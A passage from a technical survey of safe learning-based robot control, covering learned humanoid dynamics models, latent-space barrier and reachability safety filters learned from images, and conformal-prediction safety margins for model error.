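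However, learning was not safe. While a new policy trained and the model kept learning from a single simulated robot, the policy exploited small model errors, and the robot failed more than 20 times on average. Early in training, predicted rewards also exceeded actual rewards. Walking tasks needed pretraining because an untrained policy fell so often that its data were of little use. Li and colleagues therefore kept online learning in simulation and called for safety constraints and better uncertainty estimates before trying it on real robots.

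### Recent humanoid models

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained an unstructured model of the G1 on eight-step rollouts. It improved the policy by calculating how changes in the policy's actions would affect the predicted reward over 32 steps. After three hours on one GPU, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 benchmark motions, and after 9.8 hours on two GPUs it failed on none.

The model's prediction error stayed stable as the motion library grew from 1 to 264 hours, so one network could learn a much wider range of movements. However, the robot and its state variables stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dimension. The model also takes friction, joint calibration errors and the torso's centre of mass as inputs. A simulator provides these exactly, but on a real robot they would add uncertainty.

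*DynaMimic* (Xing, Huang et al., 2026) added known mechanics to this approach for the A3, another humanoid with 29 joints. The network predicts the contact force and moment at 15 parts of the body, four times per control step, plus a residual force for unmodelled effects. The equation of motion then gives the next state. The network has 395 outputs, far more than the 71 variables in the state, but physical limits constrain most of them. For example, the ground can push a foot up but cannot pull it down.

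The model's mean squared error over seven-step predictions was 14% lower than SuperMimic's on 60 long motions and 43% lower on 18 difficult excerpts. It was 43% lower on parkour motions but only 4% lower on curbs, slopes and stairs. These comparisons tested each model on trajectories from its own policy, so they also reflect differences between the policies.

Removing the equation of motion raised DynaMimic's error by 59%. However, when Xing and colleagues gave SuperMimic the same information about each body part's position and speed, its error was within 2% of DynaMimic's. Much of DynaMimic's advantage on ordinary motions may therefore come from better inputs rather than built-in mechanics.

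Among less intense motions, DynaMimic's error was about seven times larger when parts of the body other than the feet touched the ground, even though the state dimension was the same. This supports the view that high-dimensional robots are hard to model partly because of their contacts.

DynaMimic's contact rule limits the horizontal force on each body part to the friction coefficient times the vertical force. This assumption can fail when a foot hits the front of a stair, because the true force can be almost entirely horizontal. Only the residual force can then make up the difference.

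The table compares the evidence on legged robots. State sizes include redundant or derived quantities, such as joint torques.

| Source | Robot | State or observation size | Training data | Main error measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy and colleagues | Go1 | 36 | 18,000 real steps | Average error over 20 steps |
| Kotecha and colleagues | Go1 | 36 | 60 million simulated steps | Squared error over several steps |
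| Xu and colleagues | Ant | 29 | 10 million simulated steps | Position and angle error after 500 steps |
| Li and colleagues | ANYmal D, G1 | 45, 96 | 6 million simulated steps for pretraining | Relative error over rollouts |
| Xing and colleagues | A3 | 71 | Simulated tracking of 60 motions | Squared error over seven steps |

Useful models of systems with dozens of state variables are therefore possible, despite the doubt Luo and Ma's remark might raise. But the table reports only average errors, not coverage.

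### Better control and calibrated error

A policy can perform well with a model that is too inaccurate for a safety certificate. The policy receives the real state many times a second and can correct for a bad prediction at the next step, whereas a single bad prediction can invalidate a certificate.

Rare failures also have little effect on average reward. Suppose a robot that falls gets no reward for that episode. One fall in 100 episodes would then lower an average reward of 0.90 by 0.009. That drop would be hard to detect, because the tracking reward that Li and colleagues report has a spread of 0.04.

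The planner also affects reward. Kotecha and colleagues trained the models for two controllers in the same way but planned with them differently. On slopes, one controller earned a reward of 9.38 and the other 8.67, while a controller with an unstructured model earned 9.20. The ranking of the controllers therefore does not show which model was most accurate. Conversely, Lambert and colleagues note that the zero-predicting model, which matched the networks in their linear systems, would be useless for control.

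Comparing predicted with actual reward is a better check. In the simulators learned by Xu and colleagues, predicted rewards were within 0.1% of the actual ones for ANYmal but 17% too high for making Ant spin. These figures are still averages, so even the close match for ANYmal could result from errors that cancel out.

Adding structure can make a model more accurate but less well calibrated. Suppose it reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.01 but reduces the disagreement in an ensemble from 0.01 to 0.001, because every member now contains the same equations. The error goes from twice the disagreement to ten times the disagreement, so a confidence region based on disagreement would exclude the true value more often. Singh found a similar mismatch when auditing the ensemble version of the Robotic World Model, where the members shared most of their layers instead of equations.

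A wrong assumption does less harm if the learned part of the model can correct it. If the nominal mass is wrong, a residual that depends on both state and action can remove the error where the robot has been, given enough data. Elsewhere, the networks may all make similar errors because they share the same wrong mass. A residual that depends only on state cannot correct the error even on its training data. Comparing predictions with held-out transitions would reveal the cart's error of 0.04 metres per second, however closely the networks agreed, but only for states and actions included in those transitions.

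## Certificates in a learned low-dimensional state

Models built on known mechanics need a list of state variables, and a robot that works from camera images may not have one. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. If only a few facts in the image matter, such as where the robot and the obstacles are, a network can compress it into far fewer numbers. The designer can then learn both the dynamics and the certificate for this compressed state. A proof about the compressed state applies to the real system only under extra assumptions, which depend on what information the compression discarded.

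### From an image to a latent state

An *encoder* E is a network that maps an observation o, such as an image or sensor readings, to a *latent state* z = E(o). A *latent dynamics model* f predicts the next latent state z′ = f(z, a) after action a, and further networks estimate reward or danger from z. The encoder and the latent dynamics model together form a *world model*. The encoder can compress camera data because they often have an intrinsic dimension far below the number of pixels.

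An encoder trained only to make the next latent state predictable can map every image to zero, which makes prediction perfect but discards all information about the image. Designers therefore add a second task, such as reconstructing the image from z, predicting the reward, or inferring which action led from one latent state to the next. The encoder keeps the information that helps with these tasks, which may not include the information needed to tell whether a state is safe.

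### A barrier function learned from pixels

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, learned a barrier function in a latent state more than a year before the first of the latent safety filters described below. Their simulated robot has one front-facing camera, and a detector reports after each step whether the robot is in an unsafe state. The world model includes a decoder that rebuilds the image, a predictor of the reward r, and a predictor of the safety signal κ, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 otherwise. The training loss for a recorded sequence is

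Σₜ [ KL(zₜ, E(oₜ)) + MSE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + MSE(κ̂ₜ, κₜ) + MSE(ôₜ, oₜ) ].

The first term measures the difference between the latent state the dynamics model predicts and the one the encoder computes from the real image. The others are mean squared errors in the reward, the safety signal and the reconstructed image.

The safety predictor then labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and another network, B, learns to satisfy three conditions. Let z̄′ be the expected next latent state under the current policy, and take α to be a positive constant, which is the simplest case:

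1. B(z) > 0 at every safe latent state.
2. B(z) < 0 at every unsafe latent state.
3. B(z̄′) − B(z) + αB(z̄′) > 0.

The third condition is equivalent to B(z̄′) > B(z)/(1 + α). At the expected next state, B must stay positive if it is positive now, and must rise towards zero if it is negative. With α = 0.1, a value of −1.1 must rise above −1. The condition therefore also pushes a robot out of an unsafe area it has already entered, whereas the CRABS certificate requires nothing outside the certified set.

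Training penalises the amount by which each condition falls short of a small margin η. For the first condition, the penalty is max(0, η − B(z)). The policy is trained on trajectories simulated in the latent space to maximise predicted reward minus a weighted sum of the three penalties. It then collects new data in the real environment with some exploration noise and no safety filter.

Zhan and colleagues call B "barrier-like" and offer no formal guarantee, because the camera shows only part of the scene. The third condition also covers only the expected next state, not a whole confidence region, and training checks sampled states without searching for the worst ones. The first condition is too strong because it includes irrecoverable states, where B must be positive even though it must be negative at the failure that follows. If the policy ever goes from a safe state to an unsafe one, no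 function can satisfy all three conditions, and training can only lower one penalty by raising another.

Zhan and colleagues tested their method on SG6, six tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Training took 1 million steps per task, or 2 million for a four-legged robot. They compared their method mainly with LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC, which also learn latent models from images but limit only the expected total cost. Their method had fewer violations per episode in all six tasks, and fewer over all of training in every task except PointGoal2. The results appear as graphs, partly as ratios to PPO's violations, so readers can rank the methods but can't get exact counts. Reward was similar to other methods' in most tasks. In the box-pushing task, all the model-based methods earned less than the model-free ones,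 possibly because the box blocked the camera's view.

The method had some violations, which Zhan and colleagues consider unavoidable with a single camera in an unknown environment. The safety predictor also must learn from examples of violations, so the method could not meet Luo and Ma's goal of training without any.

SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also adds safety labels to the world model's training loss, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026). The planner and the safety check then share one latent state, and training on the labels should help that state retain information about danger.

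### Reachability in a latent state

A latent safety filter works with any task policy and overrides it only when danger is near. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one by learning the reachability value function in a latent space. A classifier l(z), trained on labelled images, is negative at failures. This lets the designer specify failures that are hard to write as equations, such as a spill. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then finds a function V that satisfies

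V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min { l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

The discount factor γ makes the learning problem well behaved but makes V too optimistic. Suppose γ is 0.9, l(z) is 1 and the best available next value is −0.05, so failure is unavoidable. V(z) is then 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055, and the state looks safe. The filter switches to its safety policy while V is still above zero, at 0.4 in a simulated task and 0.3 on a real robot arm, which leaves some room for this error.

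Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with three state variables, few enough for a grid method to compute the correct answer. Using images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A version with access to the true state wrongly classified 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where the car could stay safe, the image-based safety policy kept it safe in 240 cases and the true-state version in 246.

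In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter raised safe completions from 64% to 80% of 50 runs.

The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that spilled Skittles. With a deliberately poor policy, the filter reduced runs with a spill from 11 in 15 to 4 in 15, and three of those four lost only one Skittle. With a good policy, one run lost a single Skittle, both with the filter and without it.

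The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had not learned how their stiffer material behaves. They claim no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

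Later work changed how users specify failures and how the filter intervenes. *AnySafe* (2025) introduced a filter that lets the user supply an image of the failure to avoid while the robot is running. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) wanted to replace the abrupt switch to a safety policy with smooth corrections. They found that existing latent value functions do not work as control barrier functions, partly because they are trained only on the safety policy's actions and are therefore inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes.

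### Filters that detect unfamiliar transitions

A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for a situation that is missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that never entered a certain forbidden area in the training data. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next image. Checking whether the predicted latent state looked familiar would not have caught the error, because that state looked normal.

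Their filter, UNISafe, checks the transition instead. An ensemble predicts the next latent state from z and a, and each member also predicts a variance. UNISafe measures the entropy of the combined prediction and subtracts the members' average entropy. The remainder, u, represents epistemic uncertainty, so ordinary randomness should not trigger the filter. UNISafe adds u to the latent state and replaces the safety margin l(z) with

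min { l(z), c(ε − u) },

where c is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. Uncertainty above ε therefore counts as a failure, and the reachability calculation looks for actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

Conformal prediction uses trajectories held out from training to set the threshold ε so that u stays below it for a chosen share of familiar transitions. This limits false alarms but not the more dangerous error of failing to flag unfamiliar transitions, which can happen when all members of the ensemble make the same mistake and u stays low. Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe prevented failures in three vision-based tasks, including a Franka arm playing Jenga under human control, even though its training data covered only some of the possible hazards.

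### What carries over to the real system

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, proved when a latent barrier function protects the real system. Let x be the real state and x′ the next one under the policy. The latent prediction error e is the largest distance between E(x′), the encoding of the true next state, and f(E(x), a), the model's prediction, over all the states considered. Suppose that h is a barrier function with steepest slope L and that, according to the latent model, h never loses more than a fraction α of its value in one step. In the real system,

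h(E(x′)) ≥ (1 − α) h(E(x)) − Le.

If h(E(x)) is at least −Le/α, the right-hand side is also at least −Le/α, so h(E(x)) never falls below that level. The system then stays safe as long as every unsafe state has h(E(x)) below −Le/α. With L = 1, e = 0.01 and α = 0.1, unsafe states must have h(E(x)) below −0.1, rather than just below 0.

The theorem depends on three properties of the encoder and latent model:

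- **The latent prediction error has a known limit.** This must hold for every real state in the region, not on average.
- **Safe and unsafe states do not share a latent state.** If they do, no function of z can tell them apart, and the certificate must exclude both.
- **The latent state keeps every fact that affects future danger.** A full bottle and an empty one are both safe before a robot tips them, but only one can spill.

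The prediction error can be small even when the other two fail. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example with a cart and pole. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and velocity. The pole's motion does not depend on the discarded quantities, so the latent model can be exact.

They simulated two runs with the pole at the same angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and in the other it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. No monitor that receives only the latent states and actions can distinguish the two runs, however much history it stores. An ensemble of latent predictors like UNISafe's would have the same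 limitation.

Mootz and colleagues therefore add a second margin, the *fibre defect* D. Among reachable states that share a latent state, D is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state. If the hidden quantities settle, D is finite and a cautious certificate may still be possible. If a hidden quantity can grow without limit and make the system less and less safe, no certificate exists.

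They then trained 60 encoders that compressed the four state variables of a cart and pole to two numbers. Half were trained with an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The extra loss reduced the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, which corresponds to an uncertainty in the cart's position of about 6 centimetres instead of 1.6 metres. With the barrier rate α set to 4, the estimated margins would allow a certificate to cover some states for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss, and for none of the 29 usable encoders trained without it.

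The latent prediction error did not reveal this, and was slightly higher on average for the better encoders. Control performance did not reveal it either, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. These margins are estimates from samples, not proofs, and computing them required true state data that an image-based system would not have.

### A block the encoder dropped

In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a ball had to roll through a maze with one block in a random position. The encoder discarded the block, although it was plainly visible in the image. The world model was trained to predict the next latent state and to infer the action, and neither task required information about the block. Training it to reconstruct the image would have penalized the omission, but perhaps only weakly for a thin obstacle, because a reconstruction that leaves out a four-pixel object still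 gets 99.9% of a 64 by 64 image right.

The experiment compared three designs. One used the world model's latent state unchanged, one added safety labels to the world model's training, as SafeDreamer does, and one trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions overall. Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other.

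| Latent state | Size | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 192 numbers | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 192 numbers | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 20 numbers | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, yet the first accepted 15% of the dangerous actions caused by the block. Most hazards involved the walls, so this failure had little effect on the average. The smallest latent state best preserved information about the block because it was trained to predict danger. Adding the same labels to the world model's training helped little, but this result comes from one training run with one weighting of the losses and does not test SafeDreamer itself.

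Mootz and colleagues also measured how cautious a filter must be when it relies on each latent state. They divided the latent states and actions into cells and counted the safe actions that shared a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded dangerous action. They made up 96–97% of safe actions for the plain world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on cell size, and a filter that distinguishes actions within a cell can reject fewer safe actions.

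A better encoder cannot recover information that the sensors did not record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a Franka arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter with only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded in every trial.

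A simple classifier correctly judged whether there was overheating in 87% of cases from colour images and 97% from infrared. Overheating was rare, so these figures understated the difference between the two image types. When safe and unsafe cases counted equally, accuracy was 63% from colour images and 98% from infrared.

In a second task, the arm poured from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour-only model could recognise a spill once it happened, but it gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues also found that using the extra sensor only during training can make a colour-only filter safer but more cautious.

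### Does compression remove the dimension problem?

Compression works best when the designer knows which facts determine danger. Lutkus and colleagues considered two cars whose positions and headings give six state variables. A collision depends only on the cars' relative position, so the encoder keeps three numbers, two for relative position and one for the controlled car's heading. A grid with 100 points per axis would shrink from 10¹² points to 10⁶.

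Lutkus and colleagues needed no grid because they could prove that the distance between the cars minus a constant was a valid barrier function. To guarantee a separation of 4.5 despite an unmodelled disturbance, they set the filter to maintain a separation of 5. The encoder preserves the distance between the cars, which determines whether a state is safe, so it cannot map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state. However, they chose this encoder by hand, and the latent dynamics still take the other car's constant heading as a known parameter.

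The strongest argument that a learned encoder merely moves the problem is that both e and D are worst cases over the original states. The certificate may need only a small grid, but checking the encoder means searching the full space again. Lutkus and colleagues met this difficulty when they compressed a cart-pole system from four variables to two and learned a Lyapunov function V for the compressed system. They estimated e as only 0.018, but because V was steep and fell slowly, that error led to a margin of 3.1. The largest region they could certify reached only V = 6.7. They acknowledge that their numerical checks were approximate and did not rigorously verify the system. They also found it hard to enlarge the region while keeping the latent model accurate.

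Learned latent states are also often large. Nakamura and colleagues used 544 numbers for a car with three state variables and 98,304 for the bag of Skittles. A grid over the car's latent space with only two points per axis would have about 10¹⁶⁴ points. Their encoders made it possible to learn a filter from images, but the latent spaces are too large to check the filter exhaustively.

For encoders learned from images, the evidence therefore suggests that compression replaces one problem with another. Luo and Ma needed a model that was accurate and calibrated in every state variable. A latent certificate does not need accuracy in variables that have no bearing on danger, but someone must establish which variables those are. The 20-number safety encoder is the most encouraging sign that training can do this, but it still failed to distinguish 14% of the scene pairs. Its training labels also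 included collisions with the block. If a hazard had been missing from the labels, they would not have trained the encoder to keep the relevant part of the image.

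## Safety margins for model error

Luo and Ma's other suggestion was an algorithm that tolerates a less accurate model. CRABS requires h to be at least zero at each of its five predictions, so even a small prediction error can leave h negative at the true next state. A *safety margin* requires h at the prediction to exceed zero by as much as the model's error could lower it. The margin's size depends on how the designer measures that error, and only some measures grow with the state dimension.

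### From prediction error to a margin

Suppose the true next state s′ lies within a distance r of the predicted state ŝ, and h has Lipschitz constant L, its steepest slope. Then h can differ by at most Lr between the two states:

h(s′) ≥ h(ŝ) − L‖s′ − ŝ‖ ≥ h(ŝ) − Lr.

Requiring h(ŝ) ≥ Lr therefore ensures that h(s′) ≥ 0. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove safety under a more general condition,

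h(ŝ) − Lr ≥ (1 − φ) h(s),

where φ is the largest fraction of its value that h may lose in one step. Setting φ = 1 gives the simpler rule. By induction, h is at least (1 − φ)ᵗ h(s₀) after t steps, so it never becomes negative.

Setting L to the steepest slope of h can make the margin far too large. In Move, the hand-written penalty B in the CRABS certificate reaches 1 when the pole is 0.002 radians (1%) past its limit, and its slope there is 500 per radian. With L = 500, a prediction error of 0.001 radians would require a margin of 0.5, but h is only about 0.31 at the starting state. B is flat inside the limits, so the designer can use a much smaller L wherever all states within r of the prediction are inside them. The continuous-time version of the condition similarly multiplies r by the slope of h at the current state.

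### How the margin grows with dimension

To cover the whole next state, r must allow for errors in every variable at once. For example, the barrier function h(s) = 1 − ‖s‖ has a maximum slope of 1, and its certified set is a ball of radius 1. Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each variable. The table gives the margin for 95% joint coverage and the share of the ball's volume where h is at least the margin.

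| State dimension | Margin Lr | Volume left for predicted states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.020 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.031 | 88% |
| 17 | 0.053 | 40% |
| 45 | 0.079 | 2.5% |

The original ball stays certified only if the policy takes every state in it to a predicted state in the smaller ball. If the motors are too weak for that, the designer must certify a smaller set. The model is equally accurate in each variable throughout the table, so the whole loss of volume comes from having more variables. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface and any margin removes a lot of it.

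### Calibrating one number

A barrier certificate does not need to know where the next state is, only how far h can fall below its predicted value. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, call this shortfall the *barrier loss*:

Y = max { 0, h(ŝ) − h(s′) }.

If Y is at most c, then requiring h(ŝ) ≥ c ensures that h(s′) ≥ 0. Y is zero when the error raises h or leaves it unchanged, meaning h(s′) ≥ h(ŝ).

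For the 45-dimensional ball, a margin of 0.019 covers 95% of barrier losses near the boundary, compared with 0.079 for the whole state. The smaller margin leaves 43% of the volume instead of 2.5%. At the stricter rate of one miss in 100,000, the margins are about 0.045 and 0.10, so the advantage is smaller but still large.

The advantage also depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose h depends equally on all 45 variables, its steepest slope is still 1, and a single underlying error, such as a misjudged contact force, moves all the variables together. The errors then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the margin for 95% coverage rises to 0.11.

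*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) instead calibrates the length of the whole error vector and multiplies it by the slope of h. The length is also a single number, but it includes the errors in all the variables, so it tends to grow with the dimension. However, the same calibration works for any barrier or Lyapunov function. A margin for Y applies to only one h, so CRABS, which changes h in every round, would need a new margin each time.

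### Split conformal prediction

The designer can find a margin for Y without assuming anything about the shape of the errors:

1. Fix the model, h and the policy.
2. Run n new trajectories and record the largest barrier loss on each one as its score.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

If the next trajectory's score is exchangeable with the n recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), so

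P(next score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 trajectories and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee does not depend on the state dimension or the quality of the model. Model quality determines only the size of q. An accurate model might give a margin q of 0.02 and a poor one a margin of 0.4, with the same 95% guarantee. In CRABS, a margin of 0.4 would exceed the value of h at the starting state.

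Scoring each trajectory by its largest loss makes the guarantee cover every step at once, so the chance of a miss does not build up over 1,000 steps. Hsu and Tsukamoto do the same with their error vector. However, each trajectory then provides only one score. The margin is infinite if the number of trajectories n is below (1 − α)/α, so 99.9% coverage needs at least 999 episodes, or about a million steps in Move.

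The guarantee also averages over the possible calibration sets. Hsu and Tsukamoto give the distribution of coverage for a particular set, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k) when scores are continuous. With 999 trajectories and a target of 99.9%, there is a 14% chance that the true coverage is below 99.8%, making the failure rate more than twice what was intended.

### Random features with an adaptive margin

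Zhou and colleagues put a margin on the barrier condition in SafeCARL, the method that uses their control-affine model. At each step, a planner proposes an action using a version of the model drawn at random from those that fit the data, which encourages exploration. A safety filter then finds the nearest action for which

h(ŝ) − (1 − φ) h(s) ≥ q.

The score is |h(s′) − h(ŝ)|, the absolute difference between the true and predicted values of the left-hand side. It counts errors in both directions, so q can be larger than a margin for Y would be.

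The model and policy change during learning, so SafeCARL sets q by *adaptive conformal prediction*. After step k it updates the miss rate α_k used to choose the margin:

α_{k+1} = α_k + λ(α − e_k),

where e_k is 1 if the score exceeded q and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and λ is a learning rate. A miss lowers α_k and so widens the margin, while a step without one narrows it. (The paper's text describes the effect of α_k the wrong way round.) With a target of 2%, each miss has 49 times the effect of a step without a miss, so the two balance when one step in 50 is a miss.

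Zhou and colleagues tested SafeCARL on a cart-pole with four state variables and a quadrotor with nine. The cart-pole's nominal model had the wrong cart mass, pole mass and pole length. The quadrotor's nominal model had a mass of 0.8 instead of 1 and left out the wind. Both systems also had a little random noise. Zhou and colleagues used φ = 0.7 and a target miss rate of 2%, and counted an experiment as safe only if h stayed positive through all its training episodes. The baselines were LC³, a learning method with no safety constraint, and SafeCARL without its margin.

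| System | Variables in h | LC³ | Filter without margin | SafeCARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | Position and speed of cart | 0% safe | 19% safe | 100% safe |
| Quadrotor | Height and vertical speed | 0% safe | 0% safe | 98% safe |

Each figure comes from 100 experiments. Without the margin, the violations were small. For the cart-pole, the lowest value of h averaged −0.013, which at zero speed corresponds to a cart position of 2.516, against a limit of 2.5. The filter lets the system run up to the boundary, where even a slight prediction error causes a violation. A modest margin prevented nearly all violations.

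Without the safety constraint, a planner using the learned model took about 10 episodes to reach a reward on the cart-pole comparable to that of a planner using the true dynamics. The control-affine form made the filter's optimisation problem roughly seven times faster to solve, at about 0.4 milliseconds.

The 2% target is a failure probability for single steps, while the percentages in the table are for whole experiments. The quadrotor's 98% therefore matches the target only by coincidence, and the same difference applies to the cart-pole result, which the paper presents as safety within the chosen failure probability. If misses occurred independently on 2% of steps, 87% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one. A miss need not be a violation, though, because the rule aims to keep h at no less than 30% of its current value, and that reserve can absorb a small error.

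These experiments provide little evidence about high-dimensional systems, because each h depends on only two variables and the pole's angle has no safety limit. They do illustrate the benefit of calibrating one number, since errors in the quadrotor's other seven variables affect the margin only through height and vertical speed.

### CAPSULE on walking robots

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used the larger Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah systems from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The standard versions of these simulated robots have 11, 17 and 17 observed quantities, respectively. Each robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit.

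CAPSULE first trains a control-affine probabilistic ensemble on a million recorded transitions, then keeps it fixed while the policy learns. This avoids the instability that earlier work had reported when learning such models online. At each step, a filter makes the smallest correction to the action that satisfies

h(ŝ − pσ) ≥ (1 − φ) h(s) − ε.

Here ŝ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ is the average standard deviation that its members predict, and p sets the confidence level. The slack ε ≥ 0 relaxes the condition at a high penalty. A second network learns to predict the filter's corrections, so the filter corrects less as training proceeds.

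Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which all limit expected cost, with their cost budgets set to zero. They trained each method for a million steps with five random seeds and counted violations in ten evaluation episodes after every policy update. In the Hopper task, CAPSULE had the fewest violations, while TRPO-Lag earned more reward than CAPSULE but had the most violations. The pattern was similar for the Walker. CAPSULE also had the fewest violations in HalfCheetah, though all methods had many because an episode continues after the robot breaks the limit or topples.

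The results, plotted as curves without exact counts, show fewer violations but not zero, so CAPSULE does not meet Luo and Ma's goal. CAPSULE also had the million pretraining transitions on top of the million training steps that each method received, and the paper does not report how many violations those transitions contained.

The margin itself has several weaknesses:

- **It omits disagreement.** The formula uses only the standard deviations that the members predict, so it leaves out epistemic uncertainty.
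- **It ignores the action.** σ depends only on the state, so an action unlike any in the data gets no extra margin.
- **It checks one corner.** The formula subtracts pσ from every variable. In 17 dimensions the box of possible errors has 131,072 corners, and the lowest value of h may be at another one.

For an upper speed limit, subtracting pσ from the predicted speed can even make the check less cautious. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second, the predicted speed is 2.05, and pσ is 0.1. If h is the limit minus the speed, the formula evaluates h at a speed of 1.95, and the action counts as safe. A cautious check would use 2.15. The paper does not give the h used for these tasks, so the experiments may have avoided this problem. Either way, Narava and colleagues did not calibrate the margin against observed errors, and a limit on one speed does not test a margin that must cover many variables.

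### Enforcing the margin changes the data

Split conformal prediction requires a fixed policy, but enforcing the new margin with a filter changes the policy. Hsu and Tsukamoto still assume that the scores remain exchangeable. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a system with one state variable x, which is safe while x ≥ 0, to show how badly this assumption can fail. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the action, but x actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

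They calibrate with the constant action u = −0.3, which actually raises x, so every trajectory is safe. The margin for 90% coverage is about 1.34. To satisfy the condition with this margin, the filter must choose u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, because the model predicts that a positive action raises x. The action actually lowers x, and every trajectory becomes unsafe within two time units. The larger actions also produce larger model errors, so coverage falls from 90% to zero.

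Few learned models would be wrong in this way everywhere, but a model could make the same mistake about an action that is rare in its data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the change of policy. If q is the margin calculated from the latest data and r_old the margin in force when the data were collected, the new margin satisfies

r_new = q + κ |r_new − r_old|,

where κ limits how much the model error can change when the margin changes. With q = 0.8, r_old = 1 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is about 0.85.

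In a two-dimensional maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, calibrating only once gave 67% coverage. Recalibrating in every episode without the allowance gave 87%, and the full method gave 99.8%. All three kept every trajectory safe, even though two missed the coverage target. The allowance depends on limits on the slopes of the true dynamics and the policy, and the theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with episode length. CRABS would need a broader allowance, because each round also changes the policy to increase reward.

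Another option is to calibrate again after the policy is final. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) first calibrates how far a learned value function overstates safety and builds a switching policy from the result. It then runs a second calibration on trajectories of that policy, which restores the guarantee, but those trajectories have to run before the guarantee exists.

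### Average coverage and long-run coverage

Even with exchangeable data, conformal coverage holds only on average, so a margin calibrated on single steps can often be too small near the edge of the track, where the barrier condition matters most. Scoring each trajectory by its largest loss prevents good coverage on safe steps from compensating for failures on dangerous ones. Coverage is still averaged over starting states, however, so the margin can fail more often from difficult ones.

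A margin that varies with the state would help. The designer could divide each score by the ensemble's disagreement before calibrating, then multiply the resulting margin by the disagreement at each new prediction. This only requires the disagreement to rank the errors well, as it did over long rollouts in Singh's audit. It would not help where all the networks make the same mistake.

Adaptive conformal prediction has a weaker guarantee than the split version. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state that after T steps the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

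(max { α₁, 1 − α₁ } + λ) / (λT),

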